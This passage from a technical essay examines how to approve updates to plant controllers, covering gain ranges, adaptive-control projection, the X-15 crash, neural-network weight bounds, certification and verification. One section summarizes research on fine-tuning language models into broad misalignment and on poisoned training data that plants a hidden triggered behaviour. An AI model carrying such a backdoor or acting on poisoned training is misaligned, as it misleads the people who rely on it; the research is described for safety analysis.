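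The standard's parameter data items, the data files that adapt one program to different aircraft, allow approval in advance for a different reason. Engineers first define the file's structure and permitted values, then show that the program works correctly with any file that complies. After that, they only have to check that each later file's values are correct and consistent with each other.

Approving changes in advance works well for a file that holds the reactor network's alert threshold. If the threshold can range from 0.75 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01, there are 16 possible files, and engineers can test them all. But if a file held the network's 1,346 weights and each weight could take just two values, there would be about 10^405 possible files, too many to test.

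### Approving a range or a procedure

An approved range, a core operating limits report and a retraining plan all let staff make changes without returning to the regulator. They differ in how much the reviewer knows about the result.

| | Range of settings | Method for calculating settings | Plan for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Alert threshold between 0.75 and 0.90 | Core operating limits report | Yearly retraining of the coolant network |
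| What reviewers examine beforehand | The effect of every permitted value | The calculation and the safety limits it must satisfy | The data, training method and tests |
| What a change produces | One value from the range | A few new limits with engineering meanings | 1,346 new weights |
| What staff do each time | Check that the value is within the range | Calculate the limits and check them | Retrain the network and test it |
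| How it can go wrong | The plant no longer matches the original analysis | Staff use bad data or apply the method where it isn't valid | The tests miss a dangerous condition |

Reviewers who approve a range of values can work out the consequences of the worst one, but with a retraining plan they have to trust that its tests will catch every dangerous network that training might produce. The retrained coolant network described earlier did badly when cold coolant coincided with a high feed rate, and a plan that set a pass mark only for average error would have let it through. A separate pass mark for those conditions would have stopped it, but only if the plan's writers had thought of that combination.

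Repeated attempts make the tests less reliable. If an unsafe network has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and engineers try 20 such networks on independent tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts and require fresh test data after a failure.

Retraining plans, though, can deal with changes that no permitted setting can correct. If deposits in the cooling pipes alter how the reactor responds to coolant, moving the alert threshold won't teach the network the new response. A range of permitted settings is safer to approve, but it may leave staff with no approved way to fix the controller.

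### Whether the medical model suits a plant

A medical manufacturer can write one plan for a product sold to hundreds of hospitals, and test each update on data from many of them. A chemical plant may have the only reactor of its kind, so its engineers would have to write and validate a plan for that reactor alone. The medical model fits better where a company runs many similar machines, such as wind turbines or smart meters, though their local conditions still differ.

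Manufacturers of medical devices also have more dangerous events to test on than chemical plants do. If a hospital alarm is tested on 300 patients who became unstable and catches 270 of them, the manufacturer can be fairly confident that the true detection rate is between about 86% and 93%. A chemical plant may have overheated only twice in its history, and an alarm that misses half of all such events would still have a one in four chance of catching both.

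Engineers can simulate thousands of accidents, which gives the plant far more test cases, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator. If the simulator leaves out the deposits in the pipes, every version of the network can pass the tests and still command too little coolant in the real reactor. A plan for a plant would therefore need rules for checking and updating the simulator, which serves as its reference standard.

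Manufacturers can also try a new medical device on a limited group of consenting patients before releasing it widely. A plant with one reactor can't try a new network on a few reactors first, but it can run the new network alongside the old one, with only the old one connected to the valve, and compare their commands. ENEOS took a similar step before it connected its distillation model to the valves.

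Such a trial can miss errors that build up. Suppose the new network always increases the coolant flow a little too late. During the trial, the old network keeps the temperature steady, so each late command looks like a small, harmless difference. Once the new network is in control, the delay lets the reactor get hotter, and the network receives readings that never occurred in the trial.

Plants have some advantages over hospitals. Engineers can describe much of a reactor's behaviour with equations, measure the effect of a command within minutes and fit interlocks that act whatever the network does. They can also try a new version first at low production rates, where they have more time to respond to a mistake. It would be sensible to include these measures in a plan, but engineers would still need to test conditions that rarely occur at the plant.

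The medical model also depends on a regulator that approves the plan and can punish departures from it. The NRC could do this for a nuclear plant, much as it does for core operating limits. Under the US process-safety rule, chemical companies authorise their own changes, so a company would be approving its own plan. A company that retrains one network every year or two may gain little from a plan, because writing tests for networks that don't exist yet could take more work than reviewing each one when it is ready.

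## What limits on settings guarantee in a conventional controller

Reviewers can approve a range of settings in advance only if they can show that every value in it is safe. For a conventional controller, control theory often lets them do this with a formula. But the formula depends on a model of the plant and on the assumption that the settings stay fixed once chosen.

### How feedback becomes unstable

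Suppose a heater warms water that flows through three equal tanks in a row. A sensor measures the temperature in the last tank, and a controller compares it with the set point. If the water is too cold, the controller adds heat in proportion to the error, using a multiplier called the proportional gain, Kp. With a Kp of 3.5 and an error of 2 °C, the heater warms the incoming water by an extra 7 °C.

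A high gain corrects errors quickly, but the heat takes time to reach the sensor. By the time the last tank reaches the set point, the other two may already be too hot, so the temperature overshoots. The controller then cuts the heat, again too late, and the temperature swings up and down. The system is stable if these swings die away and unstable if they grow.

The gain at which the loop becomes unstable depends on the delay. If each tank takes a minute to move about 63% of the way to a new inlet temperature, a swing that repeats every 3.6 minutes shrinks by half in each tank and falls a sixth of a cycle behind. After three tanks, the swing is an eighth its original size and half a cycle late, so the controller adds the most heat when the incoming water is hottest. A gain of 8 restores the swing to its full size, so it continues indefinitely, and a higher gain makes it grow.

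Proportional control usually leaves a small permanent error, because the heater supplies extra heat only when there is an error. Engineers therefore add integral action, which sums the error over time and multiplies the total by an integral gain, Ki. This removes the permanent error, but the controller also responds to past errors, which makes the temperature more likely to swing.

### A safe range for two settings

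Control engineers write the three tanks as 1/(s + 1)³, where s is a variable that turns equations about rates of change into ordinary algebra. With proportional-integral control, the behaviour of the whole loop depends on the roots of this equation:

s⁴ + 3s³ + 3s² + (1 + Kp)s + Ki = 0

The loop is stable if every root has a negative real part, because each root then describes a motion that dies away. A nineteenth-century method, the Routh–Hurwitz test, checks this without solving the equation. For Kp between −1 and 8, the loop is stable when:

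0 < Ki < (8 − Kp)(1 + Kp) / 9

An engineer who starts from a Kp of 3.5 and a Ki of 1 can safely raise either one, but not both.

| Kp | Ki | Ki must be below | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 2.25 | Yes |
| 6.5 | 1 | 1.25 | Yes |
| 3.5 | 2 | 2.25 | Yes |
| 6.5 | 2 | 1.25 | No |

With both changes in place, the temperature swings about once every four minutes, and each swing is about 19% larger than the one before. As with the two relays whose delays had to be coordinated, testing each change separately would not reveal the growing swings.

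Reviewers can still approve a range for each setting if they check the combinations. Any Kp from 2 to 5 is safe with any Ki from 0.2 to 1.9, because the limit on Ki is 2 at both ends of that Kp range and higher in between. These ranges leave out some stable pairs, such as a Kp of 6.5 with a Ki of 1. Software could allow them by checking each pair against the formula, but staff would find two ranges easier to follow.

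Stability is also a low standard. At the original settings, a swing shrinks by half in about 5 minutes. At the corner of the box, with a Kp of 5 and a Ki of 1.9, that takes about an hour and a half. Both settings are stable, but few operators would accept the slower one.

### When the plant changes

The control loop is also barely stable at the corner of the approved range. If technicians fit a heater that delivers 3% more heat for the same command, the loop becomes unstable with a Kp of 5 and a Ki of 1.9, although both values are within their approved limits.

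A stronger heater has the same effect as raising both gains by the same percentage, so engineers can allow for it in advance. If they lower the maximum Ki from 1.9 to 1.2, the loop stays stable at every setting in the box for any heater up to 20% stronger than the original. This rules out some fast settings. Someone also has to notice if the heater's output rises by more than 20%, or if another change, such as a slower sensor, makes the formula wrong.

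### Switching between safe settings

Switching between settings that are each stable can make a controller unstable, even if the plant doesn't change. For example, a motor might hold a swinging arm at its centre position. The motor accelerates the arm towards the centre at a rate equal to the gain multiplied by the arm's distance from the centre, and a little friction slows the arm. The gain can be 1 or 4. With either value, any swing halves about every 14 seconds.

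Suppose the controller uses a gain of 4 whenever the arm is moving towards the centre and 1 whenever it is moving away. The high gain pulls the arm inwards quickly, and the low gain does little to stop it on the other side. With friction of 0.1 times the speed, each half-swing is about 1.8 times as large as the last, so after two full swings the arm is swinging about ten times as far, which testing each gain alone would not reveal.

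The usual remedy is to limit how fast settings can change. Switching the gain from 4 to 1 can at most double the swing, and switching back does not enlarge it. If the controller must hold each gain for at least 14 seconds, friction shrinks the swing by more than switching can enlarge it. For a gain that can take any value, a limit of 0.05 per second would make the move from 1 to 4 take a minute, too slow to keep pace with the swings.

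Aircraft controllers often change their settings this way, looking them up in a table as speed and altitude change. Engineers call this gain scheduling. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky proved in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* that one controller of this type keeps the motion bounded if the commands it follows vary slowly enough. How slowly they must vary depends on the machine. One change a minute would be slow enough for the arm, but might be too fast for a furnace that takes hours to settle.

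### Keeping a self-adjusting controller within limits

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs. In the tank example, it could estimate the heater's strength from how the water responds, then lower its gains if the heater is stronger than expected. Noise or an unusual disturbance can push the estimate far from the true value, and the controller then adjusts its settings using the wrong estimate.

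A common safeguard is projection, which keeps the estimates inside a chosen set. *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems* (2011) describes a buffer zone just inside the set's outer boundary. In the middle of the set, the learning rule works normally. In the buffer, projection removes part of any movement towards the boundary, and at the boundary it removes all movement outwards. The estimate can still slide along the boundary or move back inside.

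*Model Reference Adaptive Control Allocation for Constrained Systems* (2019) gives a version in which each quantity has its own minimum and maximum. Suppose a quantity may range from 2 to 5, with a buffer 0.2 wide just inside each limit, and the learning rule would raise it by 0.4 a minute. At 4.5 it rises at the full rate, at 4.9 it rises at about half that rate, and at 5 it stops rising.

Mathematicians have proved two useful things about this method. One is that an estimate that starts inside the set stays there, which *Adaptive Systems with Closed-loop Reference Models* (2012) states as a theorem. The other is an inequality. If θ is the current estimate, θ* the true value and y the change that the learning rule proposes, then:

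(θ − θ*)ᵀ(Proj(θ, y) − y) ≤ 0

The inequality means that the part that projection removes was not needed to bring the estimate closer to the true value. Stability proofs for adaptive controllers usually combine the control error and the estimation error into one quantity and show that it cannot rise. Because of the inequality, such a proof still holds when projection is added. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) uses this to show that an adaptive controller for a class of mechanical systems, such as robot arms, still settles on its target with projection.

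The inequality holds only if the true value is inside the set, an assumption that *Model Reference Adaptive Control of Systems with Gain Scheduled Reference Models* (2014) states explicitly. The set must also be convex, meaning that it has no dents. The stability proofs generally also assume that the equations for the plant have the right form, that the unknown quantities change slowly if at all, and that the actuators can carry out the commands. Suppose the set allows for a heater up to 20% stronger than the original, and a technician installs one that is 50% stronger. The estimate stops at the boundary, as designed, but the proof no longer guarantees anything about the water temperature. A narrower set protects better against wild estimates but is more likely to exclude the true value.

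### The X-15 crash

The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened before these proofs existed. The aircraft was an X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew above 350,000 feet (107 km). Its control surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight and a strong effect on the way down, so no single gain suited the whole flight. One of the three X-15s, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then held it near that level. Engineers had given the gain a fixed minimum and maximum.

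The X-15's adaptive flight control system flew 65 times, and pilots preferred it for flights out of the atmosphere. But NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) also describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large pilot commands had overloaded the electronics and hidden the small oscillations that the system used to judge its gain, so it kept raising the gain when it should have lowered it. The pitch gain was at its permitted maximum, which was far above the critical level for that part of the flight.

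On 15 November 1967, about a minute after Major Michael Adams launched from a B-52, an experiment's motor began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes how the plane gradually turned away from its heading and entered a spin. It came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, killing Adams.

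Barshi and colleagues conclude that these oscillations caused the forces that destroyed the aircraft, but they do not blame the adaptive system alone. The electrical fault started the accident, and nobody had required tests of the experiment's equipment under flight conditions. Ground controllers had clear signs of malfunction but let the mission continue. Adams also forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillations. As of 2014, the accident was still the only fatal loss of a crewed aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014).

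The fixed limits on the gain could not have solved the problem, because a gain that was useful in thin air was too high in dense air. A lower maximum would have protected the aircraft in the dive but given the pilot less help at high altitude. To be both safe and useful, the limit would have had to fall as the air got denser.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tested whether modern adaptive control would have done better. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated plane turned slowly off its heading and went into a spinning dive, much as the real one had. They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that keeps its adaptive settings within bounds and allows for actuators that have reached their limits.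 With the same fault, the simulated plane completed the planned flight.

The paper claims that all the X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but it simulated only one fault on one flight path. The 80% figure was an assumption, and the simulation did not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin. The new controller also used more measurements and had a better non-adaptive controller underneath, so the experiment doesn't show how much the bounds contributed. NASA kept pursuing the approach. The adaptive system planned for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

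### A neural network that learned in flight

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that kept learning in flight, to see whether they could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. The networks were unusually simple. The pitch network multiplied each of seven inputs by a weight and added the results. Several of these weights acted as corrections to ordinary gains, so its weights were closer to settings than the reactor network's 1,346 weights are.

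Engineers simulated damage by changing how the canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the angle of the oncoming air. A multiplier of 1 gave the normal response, and the aircraft became less stable as the multiplier went further below zero. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the phase margin for each multiplier, which is the extra delay a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, measured in degrees of a 360-degree cycle.

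| Canard multiplier | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | 12.4° | Not yet flown |

At a multiplier of −1.5, learning also let the loop tolerate a fall in gain of about 44%, up from about 18%. These large improvements were measured on a real aircraft.

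However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at −1.5, and one reached its limit. The loop's overall gain continued to rise, which reduced the stability margin at high frequencies and could eventually have made the aircraft's structure vibrate. The learning rule adjusted the weights to reduce the difference between the aircraft's actual and desired motion, without measuring the stability margin. The limits applied to individual weights, but stability depended on their combined effect, as it does with Kp and Ki.

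NASA limited the networks' output as well as their weights. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe the output limit, a "floating limiter", in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. Commands could vary freely within a window that could itself move slowly, which allowed the network to retrim a lopsided aircraft. A command that moved too fast reached the edge of the window and was slowed. If it stayed at the edge, or crossed a fixed outer boundary, the experimental system disengaged. The pilots could also switch the system off. Engineers chose manoeuvres with predicted structural loads of at most 70% of the design limit, though a few measured loads on the ailerons reached 84%.

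The two pilots disagreed about whether learning made the aircraft easier to fly. During the 2006 flights, they tracked another aircraft through a tight turn with one tail surface locked. One pilot's rating for moving quickly onto the target improved from 5 to 3 with learning on, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The other pilot's rating in pitch also improved slightly, from 4 to 3, but that pilot's rating for unwanted pitch oscillations, on a separate scale, worsened from 2 to 5. With only two pilots and a network that kept changing during the tests, these ratings are weak evidence either way, but they show that good stability margins don't guarantee good handling.

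### Tuning a controller automatically

Most plants could use software that searches for better settings and then stops, because they don't need a controller that adapts every second. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), controller tuning often involves only a few settings, or at most several tens. That makes it practical to try combinations on the real equipment.

Bayesian optimization is a popular tuning method. The software tests one combination of settings, measures the performance, and uses a statistical model to predict how untested combinations would perform and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests the most promising one. The safe version tries a combination only if even a pessimistic prediction meets the safety requirement.

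For the tanks, the requirement might be that the temperature never overshoots by more than 20%. Suppose a Kp of 3.5 gives an overshoot of 10%, and engineers are sure that raising Kp by 1 adds at most 20 percentage points. The software can then try any Kp up to 4. If the overshoot there is 14%, it can go on to 4.3. Each test can extend the safe region, but the assumed rate limits how far. If the overshoot actually rises by 40 points for each unit of Kp above 4, the step to 4.3 could take it to 26%.

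The method has worked on real control problems. In 2016, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues used it to improve a poor initial controller on a small quadrotor drone without human intervention. *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning* (Marcello Fiducioso and colleagues, 2019) reports that using it to tune a room's heating control reduced costs by 32% compared with the existing settings, while keeping the room comfortable. Both systems are less dangerous than a chemical reactor, where one bad trial could cause an accident.

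In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Christian Fiedler and colleagues found that common implementations also lose the safety guarantee, because they replace the uncertainty bounds in the proofs with rules of thumb. They proposed a version that needs only a limit on how steeply performance can change, like the 20-point limit in the tank example, but engineers still have to know that limit before the first test. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* lists safety during tuning and detecting when the plant has changed enough to need retuning as open research directions. Until software can do both reliably, a plant could confine the search to a box of settings that engineers have already analysed, and repeat the analysis whenever someone replaces the heater.

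## What limits on weights guarantee in a neural network

Engineers can approve a range for each gain in a conventional controller because a formula gives the loop's behaviour for every combination of gains within those ranges. A similar rule for retraining could forbid any of the reactor network's 1,346 weights from moving by more than 0.01. Software could easily enforce this rule by comparing two files of numbers, but the rule would guarantee almost nothing about the coolant flow.

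### One controller, many sets of weights

ReLU, a function commonly used in a network's inner units, passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so doubling its input doubles its output. If the inner units use ReLU and add no constants, an engineer can multiply every weight in the first layer by 10, divide every weight in the second layer by 10, and get exactly the same outputs. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) uses this property to rebalance a network's layers without changing what it computes.

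The two versions produce the same outputs, but a limit on weight changes affects them differently. In the rescaled version, changing a first-layer weight by 0.01 has a tenth of the effect it has in the original, and changing a second-layer weight by 0.01 has ten times the effect. A limit that is safe for one version may therefore be unsafe for the other. A proportional gain doesn't have this problem, because a Kp of 3.5 always means 3.5 degrees of extra heating for each degree of error.

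### How far a small change can spread

We can still calculate the most that a change in weights can alter a network's output, using two measures of size. The length of a list of numbers x, written ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The norm of a layer, written σ, is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can lengthen any list. Suppose an update adds to each layer's weights a change whose norm is at most δ.

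After the first layer, the old and new networks differ by at most δ‖x‖. Each later layer does two things to the difference. It stretches the existing difference by up to σ + δ, and it adds a new difference of up to δ times the length of the signal arriving from the old network. ReLU never moves two lists further apart, so it cannot make matters worse. For a network with d layers and no constants, the steps combine into one formula:

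change in output ≤ ‖x‖ × [(σ₁ + δ)(σ₂ + δ)…(σd + δ) − σ₁σ₂…σd]

Neyshabur and colleagues proved a slightly looser version of this bound by the same layer-by-layer argument. If every layer has a norm of 2 and δ is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.01‖x‖ after one layer. The second layer can increase that to 0.0201‖x‖ and add another 0.02‖x‖, for a total of 0.0401‖x‖. The third can bring the total to about 0.12‖x‖, and the bound grows quickly with depth.

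| Layers | Most the output can change | Longest output the old network could produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01‖x‖ | 2‖x‖ |
| 3 | 0.12‖x‖ | 8‖x‖ |
| 5 | 0.81‖x‖ | 32‖x‖ |
| 10 | 52‖x‖ | 1,024‖x‖ |

The reactor network has three layers of weights. If engineers scale its six readings to lie between −1 and 1, the input norm ‖x‖ is at most 2.45 and the output can change by up to 0.30. If one unit of output stands for 10 litres a minute, the flow can change by up to about 3 litres a minute, out of a range of 20.

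That is a lot for such a small update, since adding 0.0003 to each of the 1,024 weights that connect the two inner layers is enough to reach a norm of 0.01. The rule proposed at the start lets every weight move by 0.01, which allows norms of up to 0.32 in the middle layer. The formula then permits a change of about 57 litres a minute, nearly three times the range of the valve.

### Why a loose bound cannot license an update

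The worst case these figures describe can occur. In a chain of three single units, each with a weight of 2, a positive input x produces 8x. Raising each weight to 2.01 produces 8.12x, exactly as much as the formula allows. A tighter formula would need more information about the network.

A wider network reaches the bound only if the signal each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most, and no ReLU unit blocks it. This is unlikely in a trained network, so the real change is usually much smaller. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) replaces the worst case with an estimate of how strongly the output responds to small changes in each layer at a given input. This estimate should be closer to the real change, but it gets less accurate as the update gets larger.

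Suppose the safety analysis can tolerate a change of 1 litre a minute, and an update changes each layer by a norm of 0.01. With a bound of 3 litres, engineers cannot tell whether the update is safe, because the real change could be 0.1 litres or more than 1. To guarantee safety, they would have to cut the limit to about 0.0034 per layer. For a ten-layer network with the same layer norms, inputs and tolerance, the limit would be about 0.000008, and retraining could correct almost nothing.

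Even a tight bound would cover only the difference between the two networks' outputs. For the update to be safe, the old network must also have had a margin of 1 litre a minute in every condition, and the reactor must tolerate the difference for hours as well as for one command.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Low-rank fine-tuning is one possible compromise between a locked model and full retraining. It keeps a layer's original weights and adds a correction built from a small number of patterns. That number is the correction's rank. For a layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs, a rank-1 correction has 64 adjustable numbers instead of 1,024, but it can still alter all 1,024 weights. The method is popular for large language models because it needs less memory and computation than full retraining.

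Experiments on language models show that a low rank does not keep an update's effects narrow. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, on examples of insecure code. Rank-32 fine-tuning made the model misbehave on unrelated subjects too, but fine-tuning all the weights on the same data did not. Among the low-rank versions, the effect depended on the rank and on how fast the model learned. A rule that approved low-rank updates and banned full fine-tuning would have allowed the update that caused the wider misbehavior.

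*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found similarly broad effects in models with about 8 billion and 4 billion weights. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned both models on bird names from a book published in 1838. Some of the names are still in use, and each obsolete one appeared with a particular user's name. When that user later asked about other subjects, an automated judge, which the researchers found lenient, rated 72% of the larger model's answers and 77% of the smaller model's as seeming to come from the nineteenth century.

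The researchers' main finding was that some poisoned training data (examples that someone has altered or chosen to give a model a hidden fault) had little effect when they trained a model on it alone, but a strong effect after they added harmless examples of the same kind. With the obsolete bird names alone, at most 10% of answers showed the old-fashioned style. In a test with a more harmful behaviour, adding harmless examples raised the share of bad answers from 6.7% to 15.7%. This increase appeared only under instructions like those that had accompanied the poisoned data.

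Clarke and colleagues suggest that the harmless examples supply a contrast. If a telltale feature is present in every training example, training does little to link it to the unwanted behaviour. Adding similar examples that lack both lets the model learn that the two go together. In a related experiment on the 4-billion-weight model, the hidden behaviour appeared at every rank tested, from 1 to 64.

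A plant that checks each batch of training data separately could approve every batch and still end up with a faulty network. For example, records from one badly calibrated instrument might do little harm alone, but in a larger dataset they could teach the network a bad response that appears only when that instrument is in use. Reviewers need to test the network trained on the whole dataset, including under conditions found in only one source of data.

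### How much carries over to a small controller

Most of these results depend on abilities that a small controller lacks. A language model learns many styles and characters in its original training, including nineteenth-century ones, and a little more training can bring one of them out. A network that turns six readings into a flow and a risk score has learned no styles or characters, so the Qwen result is not a reason to expect that fine-tuning a coolant controller will make it malicious.

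The finding about mixed data has better support in small networks. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on mislabelled images that carried a white patch, then tested it on other digits, which had never been mislabelled. When these digits carried the patch, the classifier misread 60.5% of them if its training had included the harmless examples, compared with 9.8% if it had not. The classifier trained with the harmless examples misread at most 0.3% of digits without the patch, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the fault.

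In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained small control networks to cross a 4-by-4 grid without falling into holes, then fine-tuned them on a grid with holes in different places. Back on the original grid, the networks still chose a safe move in 88% of the squares next to a hole, but the share of safe crossings had fallen from 100% to 10% because the mistakes lay on the path the networks usually took. A common remedy, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the first task, raised the share only to 60%.

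In a second game, about collecting apples, fine-tuned networks also forgot some safe moves but never encountered the situations where they needed them. The harm from forgetting depends on which situations it affects, and a limit on the weights cannot control that. Forgetting could cause harm in the coolant network if engineers fine-tuned it on July's data and then ran it in January.

Engineers can examine small controllers much more thoroughly than language models. Testing twenty values for each of six readings means checking 64 million combinations, and an ordinary computer could calculate the network's response to all of them within minutes. Nobody can cover the possible questions to a language model in a comparable way.

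### Certifying a region of weights

A better way to set weight limits would be to start with a safety requirement and work out which weight changes satisfy it. The basic tool for this is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers.

For example, a unit might receive the values 1 and 0.5 for one set of readings. Its two weights may lie between 0.7 and 0.9 and between −0.5 and −0.3. The smallest sum is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, and the largest is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. If the next layer multiplies the result by a weight between 1.9 and 2.1, the output must lie between 0.855 and 1.575. The output therefore meets a requirement to stay below 1.6 for every combination of weights in those ranges, without anyone having to test each combination.

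Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Provably Safe Model Updates* to find what they call a locally invariant domain, a connected region of weights in which every network meets a requirement. Their software starts from the approved weights and looks for the largest box around them that still passes the check. Each weight has its own range, so weights that hardly matter can change a lot while important ones stay almost fixed. During later training, the software moves any weight that leaves the box back to the nearest edge, much as projection does for an adaptive controller's settings.

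The guarantee holds whatever data and training method engineers use afterwards. Even poisoned data could not make the network violate the certified requirement, although it could cause faults that the requirement does not cover.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a minimum accuracy on an earlier task for all the weights of a small digit-recognition network with two convolutional layers (which scan an image for patterns) and one ordinary layer. With a larger image network and several language models, they certified and retrained only the final part. The calculated ranges get looser as a network gets deeper, because the method treats related quantities as independent. For example, if a later unit subtracts a value from itself, the result is always zero, but if that value can lie anywhere between 0.45 and 0.75, the method calculates a range from −0.3 to 0.3. In a deep network, the early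 layers may have to stay practically frozen.

A certified region can also be too restrictive for a network to learn a new task. On one difficult version of the digit test, networks confined to the basic region reached only 20% accuracy on the new task. Accuracy rose to about 73% when the researchers used examples of the new task to decide which weights to leave free. Plant operators could do this for a change they expect, such as a new feedstock, but not for an unexpected one.

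Average accuracy is also a weak requirement for a controller, because a network can meet it and still fail in every cold spell. For a stricter guarantee, Anisimov and colleagues listed every dangerous square on the grid with its safe moves, then certified a region of weights in which the network always chooses one of those moves. When training was confined to that region, every crossing of the original grid stayed safe. The networks learned the new 4-by-4 grid as well as unrestricted networks did, but did slightly worse on an 8-by-8 grid.

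This is the closest research has come to a bounded update for weights, but it is still far from usable in a chemical plant. The proof needs a finite list of situations, and a reactor's temperature can take any value. Engineers could divide the readings into ranges and carry those through the network as well, but the bounds would be looser. The proof also covers only the original grid. If deposits in the cooling pipes change which commands are safe, a certificate based on the old list would guarantee commands that may no longer be safe.

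### Verifying the new network

Engineers can also retrain the network without limiting the weights and then prove again that it meets the safety requirement. For example, the requirement might be that the flow is at least 55 litres a minute whenever the reactor is above 160 °C, whatever the other readings are.

A verification program first calculates the range of outputs over all those readings. If the range is too wide to settle the question, the program splits the problem, for example by checking a ReLU unit's on and off states separately. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a simple formula that the program can check exactly. The reactor network's 64 inner units have up to 2⁶⁴ combinations of states, about 18 billion billion, but a good program can rule out most of them in large groups. Given enough time, it finds either a proof or a set of readings that breaks the requirement.

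Verifying two similar networks may involve mostly the same work. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) built a program that records which splits were useful for the old network and reuses them for the new one. They tested it on networks with 300 to 9,508 units. The smallest were versions of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with six layers of 50 units each. On these, the program checked standard safety properties over whole ranges of inputs and was on average 3.8 times faster than a conventional verifier. On image classifiers, it was 2.4 times faster at checking whether slight changes to a picture could alter the answer.

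Those updates rounded the weights to fewer digits, which usually changes a network much less than retraining does. The researchers also tested random changes to all the weights. Reusing the old proof still saved time on all five networks when the weights changed by 2%, but at 10% it was slower than starting again on four of them. Reuse would probably save no time for a network retrained from new random weights.

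For a small controller this may not matter much. In one set of ACAS Xu tests, the harder checks took the conventional verifier only about five minutes in total, and the reactor network has about a fifth as many hidden units. If a full proof takes minutes, a plant's operators have little reason to accept a crude limit on weights instead.

Ugare and colleagues also derived a weight limit that can justify approving an update, though only to the last layer, as in update C. Suppose the old proof shows that the flow always exceeds its required minimum by at least 2 litres a minute, or 0.2 in the network's scaled output, and that the vector of values entering the last layer never has a length above 4. Then the result still holds after any change to the last layer's weights with a norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of at most 0.2 / 4 = 0.05, as long as the constants stay the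 same. This limit is useful because it comes from the measured margin of one requirement in one network, and because the change passes through only one layer.

All these proofs concern the network's commands. Whether the reactor stays cool also depends on how the reactor responds to them. Similarly, the effect of the gains in a conventional control loop depends on the system being controlled. According to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), deciding whether a control loop with a neural network is stable is in general NP-hard, even if the network has a single unit, so no known method is fast in every case.

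Particular cases can be much easier. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train a controller together with a mathematical certificate that the whole loop can withstand disturbances, then verify the certificate. In simulations, they certified regions of operation up to 78 times as large as those from a comparison method they derived. Such a proof depends on the accuracy of the equations for the plant, so engineers would have to repeat it whenever the plant or the network changes.

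### Testing each version by its behaviour

When a proof is impractical, engineers can run the new network many times and count the failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of about 3/n mentioned earlier, at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, engineers need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

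If each trial covers an hour of operation, 300,000 trials would take 34 years on the real reactor. On a simulator that completes a trial in 10 seconds, they would take 35 days on one computer or about eight hours on a hundred. Each update needs a new set of trials, so monthly retraining would require 3.6 million trials a year.

The test is also hard to pass. A network that fails once in a million trials fails a tenth as often as the requirement allows, but it still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. Engineers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but they then need about 474,000 trials for the same confidence.

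Rare conditions need their own trials. In the earlier example, cold coolant coincided with a high feed rate in 0.5% of readings. If the trials include that combination at the same rate, it appears in only 1,500 of the 300,000, and passing all 1,500 shows only that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 1 in 500. A plant that expects a cold January should test those conditions separately, with as many trials as the consequences of a failure justify.

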